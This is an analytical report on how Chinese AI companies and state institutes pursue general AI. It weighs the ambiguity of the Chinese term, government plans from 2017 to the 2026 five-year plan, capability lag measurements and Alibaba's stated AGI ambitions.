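# Chinese frontier AI developers and state institutes: their commitment to general AI and the evidence on timelines

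## Who builds frontier AI in China and what "general AI" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. In China, three kinds of organisation work on the most capable AI models: large internet companies, younger companies that do little besides build models, and research institutes that the state founded or mainly funds. Several of their leaders have named AGI as their goal. The national government uses a Chinese term that can mean either AGI or something much more ordinary. Observers abroad have read the same statements, budgets and test scores and reached opposite conclusions about whether China is racing towards AGI, and they also disagree about when it might get there.

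Predicting that China will have AGI by 2030 requires knowing at least what level of ability counts as AGI, which organisation is supposed to reach it, whether that organisation will have the money and the chips, and how fast the field as a whole is moving. The date also needs defining, since "by 2030" can mean before the year starts or before it ends. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian says the first questions to settle are what one means by AGI and whom one means by China. Qian's example is an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that advertises itself as being all about bubbles, which anyone counting uses of the term as a sign of national ambition would have to include.

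### The organisations

Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu are platform companies that fund AI from other businesses such as shopping, short video, games and search advertising. DeepSeek, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), Moonshot and MiniMax are specialist developers whose main business is models, so they depend on investors' money and on what they can charge for access. The best-known state-backed institutes are the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Shanghai AI Laboratory and Pengcheng Laboratory.

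| Organisation | Kind | City | Founded | Main model or project | Owner or funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Platform | Hangzhou | 1999 | Qwen | Listed company |
| ByteDance | Platform | Beijing | 2012 | Doubao | Private: founders, staff, investors |
| Tencent | Platform | Shenzhen | 1998 | Hunyuan (Hy) | Listed company |
| Baidu | Platform | Beijing | 2000 | ERNIE | Listed company |
| DeepSeek | Specialist | Hangzhou | 2023 | DeepSeek V4 | Liang Wenfeng 67.4%; outside investors |
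| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Specialist | Beijing | 2019 | GLM | Listed company; began at Tsinghua University |
| Moonshot | Specialist | Beijing | 2023 | Kimi | Private; Alibaba and Tencent among backers |
| MiniMax | Specialist | Shanghai | 2021 | MiniMax M series | Listed company |
| BIGAI | Institute | Beijing | 2020 | Tong Tong, a simulated child | Beijing city government, central ministries |
| BAAI | Institute | Beijing | 2018 | Wu Dao and Emu models | Beijing city government, science ministry |
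| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Institute | Shanghai | 2020 | Intern models | Shanghai city government |
| Pengcheng Laboratory | Institute | Shenzhen | 2018 | Computing platforms, large models | Guangdong and Shenzhen governments |

The specialist AI companies are very young. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund's AI research unit, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, still holds more than two-thirds of the company after a fundraising that cut his share from 81.65 per cent (The Straits Times, *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising*, 2026). Moonshot takes its Chinese name from a Pink Floyd album, and its founders reportedly launched the company on the album's fiftieth anniversary (City News Service, *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open*, 2026).

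The three kinds overlap more than the table suggests. Chen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, that Alibaba and Tencent both back Moonshot. Tencent and the state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund have also invested in DeepSeek, according to Fortune (2026). Baidu and Pengcheng Laboratory jointly launched a 260-billion-parameter language model in 2021. Because a success at Moonshot is partly Alibaba's success, counting the two as independent evidence requires caution.

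The evidence is mixed on how much the institutes matter at the frontier. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by a German research institute on China, describes state-backed laboratories such as Shanghai AI Laboratory as front-runners in advanced AI development. Recent rankings suggest they are not, at least among released models. On the website Arena, users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. The Chinese models that ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) picked out from Arena's general and front-end coding lists in late November 2026 all came from companies: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi. These rankings measure users' preferences, and an institute may do useful research without releasing a popular model.

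The phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan recently entered the field. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares this to Apple and DoorDash building language models from scratch.

### What counts as AGI, and what the Chinese term means

*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines general AI as AI that replicates or exceeds most human cognitive skills, including planning, continual learning and creativity. The definition at the top of this section is close to that one. People who build AI in China use other definitions. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has described AGI as able to perform more than 80 per cent of human capabilities, and then immediately discussed the share of world output that goes on wages. In an interview reported in *Song-Chun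 Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), Zhu Songchun, who heads BIGAI, said the system must handle an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and act from its own values instead of being driven passively by data.

Wu and Zhu have different targets, and neither is simply a harder version of the other. A model that did four-fifths of the world's office work on request would meet something like Wu's standard but fail Zhu's, because it waits for instructions. In remarks that appear in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Zhu calls Tong Tong the first AGI agent. Tong Tong is a simulated child that began in a virtual room with some toys and now does chores and follows up clues in a virtual town. As Zhu uses the term, China already has AGI, though Tong Tong is nowhere near Wu's standard. Geopolitechs adds that Chinese companies often have no shared internal definition of AGI, so what an executive says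 about it may be only a personal view.

Translation makes the meaning of "general AI" even less clear. The Chinese term is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), in which the first two characters mean "general" or "general-purpose" and the last four mean "artificial intelligence". Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* lists three English versions in use: "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence". It also cites the state-run *Economic Daily*, which defines the term as a system with universality, autonomy, creativity and the capability to learn, without comparing it with people.

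A clause in China's five-year plan for 2026–30 shows what hangs on the choice. The original, which the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* reproduces, is 探索通用人工智能发展路径. The newsletter article *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) has "exploring pathways towards AGI development". Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, has "exploring development paths for general artificial intelligence". Put more bluntly, the two readings are:

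- "Explore paths to artificial general intelligence." The planners want a machine that matches people, and want researchers to find out how to get one.
- "Explore ways of developing general-purpose AI." The planners want better versions of something that Alibaba and Moonshot already sell.

The Chinese wording is just the disputed term followed by "development path". The English adds "towards", which implies a destination not yet reached.

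Specialists disagree about which reading is normal. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) reviewed hundreds of Chinese documents and concluded that the term covers a general search for more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of human ability, equal it or exceed it, so they preferred "general AI" in English. CSET's translators cite the same work when they choose "general purpose AI". The modest reading also has some official support. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, used the term in 2023. A few months later, an opinion article in the Party newspaper *People's Daily* explained it by contrast with "specialised" AI, meaning AI built for one task. That example comes from ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 about whether China is racing for AGI.

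However, Hannas and Chang themselves later told Kuo, in an interview for *The Diplomat*, that readers should stop worrying about the wording. Their team had by then looked at thousands of documents and found that writers used the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They also noted that the researcher Pei Wang had proposed the Chinese term as a name for the concept his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising in English as AGI.

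The origin of the term seems to be weak evidence of what officials mean by it, because they need not use a phrase as its inventor did. The bracketed "AGI" is better evidence, but only of what the writers who add it mean. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an article by Rong and Hu in the armed forces' newspaper, uses the English letters in its Chinese title and describes a higher level of intelligence than ordinary AI, so there is little doubt about its meaning. When a planning document uses 通用人工智能 without the English letters or a nearby comparison to people, the meaning is unclear. This ambiguity is one reason the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* can trace AGI policy back to 2017 while ChinaTalk finds no clear evidence that senior policymakers expect AGI soon.

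### Weights, capex, compute and lag

A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest available at the time. Many Chinese frontier models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters (the numbers that encode what the model learned) and anyone can download them, run the model and adapt it. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) notes that this is mostly what people mean when they call AI "open source". Outsiders can test an open-weight model themselves, but the weights don't reveal what it cost to train.

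Capital expenditure (capex) is spending on long-lived assets, which for AI are mostly chips, servers and data centres. Listed companies publish their capex, but the figure usually covers the whole firm, not just its AI research.

Computing power, or compute, is the amount of calculation available on chips to train and run models. It depends on more than the number of chips in the country, because chips scattered across many small data centres are hard to use for one large training run, and Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Zhipu reportedly delayed its releases when the United States tightened its rules on such rentals (Tom's Hardware, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*).

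Capability lag is the time between a leading model reaching a test score and a follower reaching the same score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures it with an index that combines several tests. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open-weight model had scored higher, so the lag had grown by the 29 days since the release, to 93 days. The lag also depends on the test. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, put open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests whose questions are private.

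### Four claims that people run together

"China is going for AGI" can mean four things, each of which needs its own evidence: that an organisation wants AGI, that it spends heavily on AI, that its models are close to the frontier, or that it will reach AGI by some date.

Liang Wenfeng has said that DeepSeek's destination is AGI, and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin has called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Such statements are easy to make. Zhu complains that most company people who speak of AGI use the word to raise money and attract attention, although Zhu runs a competing research programme and is not neutral. A stated aim is more convincing when a company does something that would be wasteful if the aim were untrue. Fortune reports that DeepSeek's managers told potential investors that research would come before short-term commercial returns. That could deter some investors,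 so it is stronger evidence than a slogan, but it remains a promise until the company actually gives up revenue, and even a company sincerely committed to AGI may lack the chips to build it.

Heavy spending does not show that a company wants to build AGI either. Alibaba's plan to put 380 billion yuan into cloud and AI hardware over three years is as consistent with a cloud company expecting more customers as it is with Wu's talk of AGI. According to People's Daily, China's daily use of AI models has passed 500 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), and serving that demand requires new data centres whether or not the companies building them believe in AGI.

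Spending is also an unreliable guide to who is near the frontier. A company can have the money but be unable to buy or rent the best chips. And Moonshot, a private company founded in 2023, had the world's highest-scoring open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, ahead of those from far richer firms.

Being close to the frontier does not show that China will reach AGI by 2030, though I think this inference is the most common mistake in the public debate. If the leading developer, in whatever country, reaches AGI at time *T*, and the best Chinese developer is then *L* behind, China reaches AGI at *T* + *L*. Measurements of capability lag help estimate only *L*. If *T* is the middle of 2029, a lag of three months gives autumn 2029, and a lag of nine months gives spring 2030, which meets the date only if "by 2030" includes 2030 itself. If *T* is 2035, China misses 2030 even with a lag of one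 week. Rival estimates of the lag differ by a few months, which matters much less than the years of disagreement about *T*.

Raschka points out that the published lag may be too short, because laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Some of the closeness may also come from distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Several Chinese laboratories deny relying on it. If they do rely on it, American developers can lengthen the lag by guarding their models better, and Tom's Hardware gives an estimate of up to nine months if that and the chip restrictions take hold. The calculation also assumes that everyone is taking the same approach. Zhu wants China to pursue general AI with small amounts of data and a different design. If he is right, a lag measured on language-model tests would be of little use in predicting when his institute would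 achieve it.

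## What government plans say about general AI and about 2030

The 2030 date in this debate comes from a plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, released in July 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT. The central government has since issued several more texts on AI. These include passages on general AI and dated targets for other things, but no date for general AI.

A national plan in China is mainly a signal. The top leadership gives a direction in a sentence or two, the Party's newspapers explain what it means, and ministries and provinces then write the action plans and funding calls that allocate money. A phrase in a plan is therefore weak evidence on its own, and how officials later acted on it is better evidence.

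### The 2017 plan and its targets

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan has three stages. The figures below come from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

| By | Standing of Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels worldwide | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
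| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications at world-leading levels | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The phrase that outsiders remember describes the last stage, when China should be "the world's primary AI innovation center". This goal concerns China's rank relative to other countries, so China could meet it without AGI existing anywhere if AI stopped improving tomorrow and Chinese companies moved slightly ahead of American ones. A Chinese company could also build AGI in 2030 and China could still miss the goal, if an American company had built it in 2029.

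The money targets also contain no jump of the kind that might follow from machines able to do most human work. Going from 400 billion to 1 trillion yuan in five years takes growth of about 20 per cent a year, slightly less than the 22 per cent that the previous stage required. These are minimum figures, but they are what planners set for a healthy growth industry. Six years later, Bai Chunli, a former president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was still describing 2030 in terms of industry growth. In a speech covered in Huanqiu's *中科院原院长白春礼:2030年我国人工智能核心产业规模将超过1万亿元* (2023), Bai cited a forecast that the core industry would pass 1 trillion yuan by 2030, and listed weak core technology and a serious shortage of top talent among the problems to fix.

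The 2017 plan mentions general AI in a line about research on "data-driven" mathematical models and theories of it. In *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, calls this a single passing mention. The plan's list of fields where China should achieve major breakthroughs by 2030 includes brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence, but not general AI.

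The follow-up was also modest. The industry ministry's action plan for 2018–2020, which appears in DigiChina's *Translation*, focused on bringing AI into manufacturing. The government also announced an AI "megaproject", but according to ChinaTalk it came to about $300 million, divided among dozens of small research projects.

### The Politburo's sentence and what officials did with it

In late April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing general AI, to build an innovation ecosystem and to guard against risks. Heide says this was the first time the official summary of a Politburo meeting had promoted general AI. *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023), published in The Star, used the stronger English term "artificial general intelligence". The sentence in the Politburo summary does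 not include a date, a budget or a definition of general AI.

The *People's Daily* article that followed is usually cited as evidence for the modest reading, because it contrasted general AI with AI built for one task. The longer passage that Chan translates is more ambiguous. The writer says general AI is "also known as strong AI", a term English-speaking researchers normally reserve for machines with human-level minds, and describes it as drawing inferences the way people do and solving unfamiliar problems creatively. Yet the writer's example is a system that combines text, images and speech, which fairly describes the chatbots then arriving. Chan still takes the article as support for "general-purpose AI". It seems more likely that the writer saw ChatGPT and its rivals as the beginning of strong AI and did not distinguish between the two. If so, we can't tell from the article what the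 Politburo meant.

The funding call that followed, from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, is more informative. It made general AI a focus area alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. According to ChinaTalk, the projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train AI models) by 2025. American companies were building clusters of around 100,000, roughly a hundred times as many. One call does not limit total state support, and companies can build larger clusters with their own money. But if the ministry had understood the Politburo to mean human-level AI in the near future, it would presumably have asked for larger clusters.

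Within weeks of the Politburo meeting, Beijing's city government issued measures to promote general AI. It called the need for computing power "urgent" and planned to pool the capacity of Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre for teams training large models. Heide reports that the city also wanted research on alternative approaches to general AI and on "intent alignment", which means getting a system to do what its users intend. The interest in alignment suggests that the city wanted more than better office software. Most of the other measures concerned computing power, training data and applications, and Chan finds them hard to distinguish from ordinary support for AI.

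Enthusiasm in Beijing then cooled, at least for a while. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) cites reporting that some delegates to the national legislature supported an AGI "moonshot" in 2023, but that by the 2024 session most considered AGI a distant goal with little connection to the country's economic problems.

At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi Jinping spoke of seizing the opportunity and winning the advantage, and called for advances in basic theory. State television's headline on the session used the phrase "maintain an application-oriented approach". Matthew Johnson, whose article for the Jamestown Foundation argues that AGI is central to state strategy, treats the session as a tacit endorsement of AGI. Rinehart cites it as evidence that China wants AI adoption instead. According to Chan, Xi did not mention AGI, so Johnson and Rinehart are both inferring China's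 position from what the session emphasized.

In August 2025 the State Council published its opinions on "AI+", the government's programme to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life. Under its new targets, AI devices, agents and applications should reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and should be everywhere by 2035. Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, describes these targets as aspirations that show officials and companies where to direct their effort. They measure how many people and organisations use AI, so near-universal use of a mediocre assistant would meet them. Chan finds no direct reference to AGI in the opinions and compares them to "Internet+", a 2015 programme that did much the same for the internet.

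### One clause in the 2026 plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, followed in March 2026. In *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), the consultancy Trivium China calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. This is true only if the research topic in the 2017 plan does not count. Still, a five-year plan ranks above most other documents, and this mention is the best single piece of evidence for the view that Beijing wants AGI.

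It is also very short. A full English version, EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, translates it as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese sentence reproduced in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* has no word for "actively", so the translation makes the planners sound keener than they were. The clause ends a sentence that encourages innovation in AI agents, robots, and models that handle images and sound as well as text. In the next sentence, the planners say they want valuable applications to drive improvements in general-purpose and industry-specific models.

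The plan's box of frontier science projects contains a firmer commitment, to build rather than explore. Under brain science, alongside the treatment of brain diseases and methods of detecting neural activity, the planners intend to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". The AI entry in the same box covers chips, basic software, model design and research on interpretability and decision-making, but does not mention general intelligence. The plan's most definite statement about general intelligence therefore concerns a research route quite different from the language models that Alibaba or DeepSeek sell.

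The plan also has a table of twenty main indicators, most with a value for 2030. None measures what AI can do. The closest is the share of the economy that comes from core digital industries, which should rise from 10.5 to 12.5 per cent. The planners also want urban unemployment below 5.5 per cent, labour productivity growing faster than GDP, and the average worker's schooling up from 11.3 to 11.7 years, and they expect AI to help create jobs. If they believed that machines would match human workers within the plan's period, they would probably not have written this table without very large caveats.

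That argument is limited because Chinese planners sometimes set low targets and then exceed them by a wide margin. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University makes this point about clean energy in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan. China's solar capacity grew far beyond what the previous plan suggested. The missing AGI target is good evidence that planners did not want to commit to AGI by 2030, but weaker evidence about how much Chinese developers will do.

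The new five-year plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan, according to a count by Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society calls AI the organising logic of a broad industrial transformation. In the same DigiChina collection, the writer Johanna Costigan compares the plan with the government's annual work report for 2026, which did not mention AGI. Costigan infers that officials see general AI as a longer-term goal that belongs in the five-year plan but not among this year's priorities.

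### How 2030 became a date for AGI

Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, called the 2017 plan's aim of making China the world's main AI innovation centre "attention-grabbing" and correctly treated it as a very broad national effort.

Seven years later, in March 2025, OpenAI gave the White House a different version in its proposals for a national AI plan. It wrote in a single sentence that America's AI industry was approaching AGI and that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI did not write that China plans to have AGI by then, but readers will naturally connect AGI with the 2030 date and conclude that Beijing has set a deadline for it.

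The 2017 plan is the most likely source of the 2030 date, since the later targets for that year concern adoption and the wider economy. If so, OpenAI's letter changed the goal to overtaking the United States, although the plan's stages name no rival country. The plan also covers AI as a whole, but the letter mentions AGI just before the date. In October, OpenAI (2025) repeated the claim in a submission arguing for more American power plants, this time describing a Chinese goal to "lead the world on AI by 2030". That wording is much closer to the plan's, apart from the submission's reference to overtaking the United States.

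American companies had practical reasons to talk this way. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke note in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* that companies used the race with China to ask for energy infrastructure, relief from state regulation and access to copyrighted data. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the head of the data company Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, telling the president that America must win "the AI War". The companies' interest in the claim helps to explain why a loose paraphrase spread more widely than the text, though it does not make the claim false.

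Another mistake is to read a target as a forecast. Chinese five-year plans end in 2020, 2025 and 2030, so targets for those years reflect the planning calendar rather than a judgement about when a technology will arrive. In 2014, China's leaders set a goal of leading every major segment of the semiconductor industry by 2030. Four years before that deadline, Chinese chipmakers still could not buy the most advanced lithography machines and struggled to make leading-edge chips in volume, as Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April. The goal was real, had large sums behind it and raised no dispute about translation, but observers could learn little from it about where the industry would be. An official target of AGI by 2030, if one existed, would deserve the same caution.

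### Is Beijing racing?

Johnson cites a continuous record of interest as evidence of a state drive towards general AI. The record starts with the research topic in the 2017 plan and Xi's call in 2018 for scientists to enter AI's "uncharted zones". Local governments then took up general AI by name. Anhui province wrote a three-year action plan for it, and Shanghai launched a programme in 2025 that covered embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a centre for AGI software in 2024. CSET found an earlier example from May 2021, when one of the academy's institutes, Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan announced a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI", although its first task was to bring AI into the city's industries. Interest in general AI within the Chinese state clearly began before ChatGPT and extends beyond a single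 Politburo sentence.

Johnson's best argument, which doesn't depend on any of these phrases, is that Beijing sees spreading AI and advancing it as parts of one strategy. Use across the economy brings in money and political support, and frontier research secures control of the technology. On this view, official enthusiasm for smart factories is not evidence against a commitment to AGI. That is logically right, but it also makes Johnson's thesis compatible with almost any application policy, so the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere, and some of what Johnson offers is weak. At a meeting in June 2025 the industry ministry told its units to plan for "general large models" alongside industry-specific ones, and Johnson concludes that AGI had moved to the core of industrial strategy. But the ministry's phrase, 通用大模型, is the ordinary term for a model that is not specialised, not the term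 for AGI. The passages Johnson quotes from the AI+ opinions concern agents, scientific models and AI in public administration. Johnson calls these "AGI-adjacent", a label the State Council did not use.

In October 2025, Johnson expected Beijing to set more prescriptive targets for computing power, model capability and the use of agents. The five-year plan of the following March allows a test of that prediction. The planners included general AI, which Johnson's account predicts better than its rivals do. However, the plan's chapter on computing power and algorithms gives no number for any of the three, and on model capability the planners promise only a better system for evaluating it.

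On the other side, ChinaTalk staged a debate between a believer and a sceptic in early 2025 and sided with the sceptic. As evidence that the government was willing to delay AI, the sceptic notes that Baidu had a demonstration version of its chatbot ready in March 2023, then waited months for regulators to finish their rules and grant a licence. The sceptic also quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's science and technology commission, as saying that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The believer replies that this was diplomatic talk meant for Americans. That is possible, but it doesn't explain Baidu's delay.

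Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke came to a similar conclusion in The Wire China in September 2025. They wrote that most influential policy advisers see today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it, and that the leadership had not made AGI a priority or a target. They use this to argue for cooperation between the two governments, so they too have a policy to promote. Chan, writing a month before the plan came out, suggests reasons why Chinese officials might be calmer about AGI than American ones: they doubt that it is close, they don't assume that the first country to get there wins everything, and they see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, where what matters is how well a country uses it.

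The 2026 plan weakens these accounts but does not overturn them. General AI is no longer missing from China's main planning documents, and "exploring" it for five years is a policy of some kind. But there is still no target, and The Wire China's claim that AGI was not a national priority looks about as sound as before. Chan went a little too far in April, after the plan, by telling the committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". That is hard to reconcile with officials having just written that they would look for a way to achieve it. Costigan's description in the DigiChina forum fits the text best. Beijing has accepted general AI as a worthwhile aim for researchers but has declined to stake the country's future on it.

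### What a state drive for AGI would look like

ChinaTalk said it would change its verdict if the government or major investors radically centralised resources, or if the tone of public statements changed. Chan suggests watching chip imports, control of computing power, and whether leading models stay open. For comparison, the five-year plan shows how Chinese planners write when they are in a hurry.

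In the chapter on core technologies, the planners promise "unconventional measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, but they do not list AI. Chan compares the chip effort to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Huawei coordinates a network of chip factories and equipment makers, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the lithography machine that China cannot buy. China has no similar effort for general AI.

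China's chip programme doesn't indicate whether the government is determined to have AGI. A government with that aim might well begin with chips, because a Chinese AGI effort lacks them, but China would want its own chips for phones, cars and missiles even if nobody had ever thought of AGI.

Import policy better distinguishes wanting AGI from expecting it soon. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that when the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China, Beijing limited purchases to protect domestic chipmakers. Chinese developers therefore have less computing power today, in exchange for a stronger domestic chip industry later. A government that expected AGI in three or four years, and thought that arriving first mattered, would make the opposite trade. The policy is fairly strong evidence against a belief in short timelines, but not against wanting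 AGI, since a government that expected it in the late 2030s could sensibly make the same choice.

The planners want "feasibility studies" for ultra-large clusters of AI chips, which are needed to train a frontier model. Triolo describes this as exploring whether to build them. Most of the plan's other computing measures distribute work across many sites. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains in the DigiChina forum that the national computing network will send jobs to underused data centres. She adds that the state is pushing organisations towards shared cloud services because only about 28 per cent use them, against roughly 60 per cent in the United States. These measures help a country get more out of scarce chips, but they do little for a single very large training run. Chan sees no sign of the state taking over the data centres of Alibaba or Tencent.

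A government racing for AGI would be unlikely to let its companies give away their best models. Leading Chinese laboratories were publishing open versions of their most powerful models when Chan wrote in February, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in the summer of 2026, Xi again praised open source, and the heads of Chinese laboratories said that nobody in government was pressing them to close their models. But there have been hints of a change since Chan wrote. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) also pointed to news reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced models, and warned that the consensus might not last.

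A dedicated budget would be the clearest sign of government commitment to AGI, but the national texts contain none. Such funding could appear among the major science projects "for 2035" that planners intend to start early. The plan's chapter on frontier science does not name the subjects of these projects, and an AGI project among them would change this assessment.

Chan finds a secret state AGI programme unlikely, partly because officials use the Chinese term openly and have not stopped company founders from talking about AGI. The second point is weak, since the founders' talk could serve as cover for such a programme. The shortage of chips is a better reason for doubt, because a secret laboratory with a frontier-scale cluster would have to take its chips from companies that already complain of having too few.

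The plan also gives leading companies more freedom to choose their own technical routes, even on projects the state pays for. Charles Sun of Yale observes in the DigiChina forum that the government does not tell firms which models to build. It makes some choices cheaper through subsidised electricity and preferences in public purchasing. Whether anyone in China seriously attempts AGI before 2030 therefore depends mostly on how a handful of companies decide to spend their own money.

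## Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu

The four platform companies have far more money than China's specialist AI developers, but it is harder to tell what they are trying to build. Each would need a great deal of AI even if nobody ever achieved AGI. Alibaba rents out computing power, ByteDance sells advertising around short videos, Tencent runs games and office software, and Baidu has a search engine and a fleet of robotaxis. The same chips can switch between training experimental models, answering customers' questions and choosing advertisements, but they appear in the company's accounts as a single purchase.

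One way to judge each company's commitment to general AI is to consider what it would do if its leaders expected AI to remain just a useful product. It would still buy chips, hire good researchers and release better models every few months. It would be less likely to fund years of research with no product in view, reserve scarce chips for that research while customers waited, or turn down a quick way of climbing the rankings. The share of chips each company keeps for research would be the most useful figure, but companies do not normally publish it. Most of the evidence therefore comes from how they organise their research and what they have given up for it.

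### Alibaba

Eddie Wu is chief executive of both Alibaba Group and its cloud business. On 24 September 2025, at the cloud business's annual conference in Hangzhou, he said that AGI was certain to come and would be only a step towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence and keeps improving itself. In the full translation in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, he says AGI "now appears inevitable". The Jamestown Foundation quotes firmer wording in Chinese, AGI已是确定性事件, which roughly means "AGI is already a certainty".

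In the speech, Wu defined AGI as a system with human-like general cognitive abilities and said its purpose was to free people from 80 per cent of routine work. Earlier that year, Wu had applied the 80 per cent figure to human capabilities in general. The stated purpose is much less demanding than the definition, because a machine could take over most routine work and still be far from matching people at everything else.

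Wu describes three stages on the route to ASI. In the first, models learn from people by training on internet text, and pick up general skills such as conversation and multi-step reasoning. In the second, people set a goal, and the model breaks it into tasks and carries them out with software tools, including tools it writes itself. Wu said in 2025 that the world was in this second stage, and treated coding as the critical skill because an agent that writes its own software can in theory take on problems of any complexity. In the third stage, AI improves itself.

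Wu thought models still lacked two things they needed for self-improvement. The first was raw data about the physical world. Wu gave the example of a car company planning next year's product. An AI system today would work from surveys and summaries written by people, but with all the underlying vehicle data it could design a better car than people could through any number of meetings. The second was self-learning, in which models build their own training systems, redesign their architecture and adjust themselves after every interaction.

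AGI does not appear as a stage in this scheme. But six weeks later, at another conference, Wu named the three stages as intelligent emergence, AGI and ASI, as Zhang (2025) reported for the news site TMTPost. If the middle stage is the same in both versions, Wu believes the world has already entered the AGI stage, and the "certainty" may mean little more than that agents will keep spreading and improving.

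Wu gave no date for AGI or ASI. The only year Wu attached to Alibaba's own plans was 2032, by which time its data centres should use ten times as much energy as in 2022. Much of the rest of the speech was about the cloud. Wu expects households, factories and companies to run countless agents around the clock, and thinks that only five or six "super AI clouds" in the world will be able to supply them. Alibaba intends to be one of them. The forecast implies enormous demand for what Alibaba sells, so it would be useful to the company whether or not Wu believed it.

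There are reasons to think Wu believes it. Afra, who wrote about the speech in ChinaTalk, considers it the first time a major Chinese technology company seriously promoted superintelligence. Wu had rarely spoken in public, and large Chinese internet companies had avoided grand visions since 2020, when the stock-market listing of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, collapsed soon after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised the country's regulators. A speech like Wu's would have been risky in the years that followed, but most of that risk had probably gone by September 2025. ChinaTalk's editor, introducing Afra's essay, found Wu's delivery sincere but thought the new tone had more to do with the jump in Alibaba's share price, which was driven by cloud growth and a repeated promise to spend. The two explanations are compatible. Wu had also raised the theme before, telling the same conference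 in 2024 that the world was in the "early stages of the AGI transformation", according to the text on Alibaba Cloud's website.

Matthew Johnson goes further in an article for the Jamestown Foundation, treating Wu's claim as a sign that the Chinese state considers AGI attainable and necessary. A chief executive's speech to cloud customers is weak evidence for that. The State Council's AI+ opinions, published only a month earlier, did not directly mention AGI, so if Wu was following Beijing's lead, he went well beyond it.

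Alibaba is clearly close to the frontier, though its motives are much harder to assess than its models. Its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, came out in preview on 11 November 2026 and in its final version five days later, according to Exame's *Alibaba lança Qwen4-Max, nova IA que interpreta imagens e vídeos* (2026). Alibaba reported higher coding scores than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. These are the company's own tests, but Alibaba was also among the leading Chinese developers in the late-November Arena rankings.

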